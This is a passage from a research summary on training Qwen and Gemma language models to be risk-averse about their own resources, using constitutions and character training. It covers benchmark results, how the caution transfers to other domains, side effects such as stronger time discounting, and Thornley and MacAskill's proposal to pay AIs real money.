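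The researchers also changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision in a longer task or asking the model to divide a budget. On the two Qwen models, the best constitutions led to the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Zhang and colleagues' methods. This comparison favors the constitutions because it uses the best of 12 for each model. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

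Models trained on menus of options often put the whole budget into the gamble when there was no menu. After character training, by contrast, Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to the target agent's point of indifference.

Over-caution is also hard to measure. The benchmark includes "steal" options, which an agent with an α of 0.10 would choose and the target agent would not. But in one question the "steal" option has the higher average payoff, $1,670 against $614, so a model with no caution would choose it too.

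### Caution about the wrong things

In the Gemma models, caution about money transferred strongly to hours of computing time, and more weakly to saving lives and to a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues score the target agent's choice as correct in all of these cases, but a developer may not want the model to be cautious in all of them. In the disease problem, an agent with an α of 0.01 per life would rather save 41 people for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The constitutions limit the model's caution to its own resources, so weak transfer to a user's money may be a good result.

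General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, and most other attitudes changed little or inconsistently. But all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This could make deals more expensive, because Thornley and MacAskill would defer some payments until people can judge the work. If an AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment after five years would have to rise from $633 to about $3,000.

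The models in both experiments chose between imaginary sums, and a more capable AI might not treat those like real money. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs real money during ordinary reinforcement learning, with each further point of reward earning more than the last. For each point to add 0.1 to the utility of an agent with an α of 0.01, the first must pay $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. Because each point adds the same utility, training that maximises the average reward also maximises the expected utility of the money. This teaches caution only if more than two levels of reward are possible. If the AI can only pass or fail, it will maximise its chance of passing whatever its attitude to risk, so Thornley and MacAskill would also let it bet on its own success.
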